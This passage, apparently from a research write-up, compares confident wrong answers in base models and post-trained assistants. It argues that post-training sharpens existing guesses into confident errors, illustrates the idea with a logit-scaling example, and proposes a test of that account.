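The uncertainty account fits the base models well. No more than 1 percent of their wrong answers passed the confidence threshold, and over 96 percent of the answers that passed were right. Confident errors were rare in these tests, and some are to be expected if the training data contain falsehoods.

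Random sampling and internal representations both help explain hallucinations in assistants. Between 5 and 16 percent of the assistants' wrong answers were confident, so most fell below the confidence threshold. The confident errors often recur when the model is resampled, and their immediate cause is the model's weights and the prompt. Model size may also contribute, since Liang and colleagues found that confident errors tend to become more common in larger models.

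Many of these confident errors may have begun as ordinary guesses. Suppose a base model gives three answers probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent. If post-training multiplied all the logits by four, the first answer's probability would rise to 99.3 percent without any new knowledge. The model would still be wrong on 30 percent of such questions, but it would now give the same answer almost every time. It would be wrong because it lacks the knowledge, and confident because post-training changed its weights. Researchers could test this by checking whether an assistant's confident errors were already the base model's leading guesses on the same questions.
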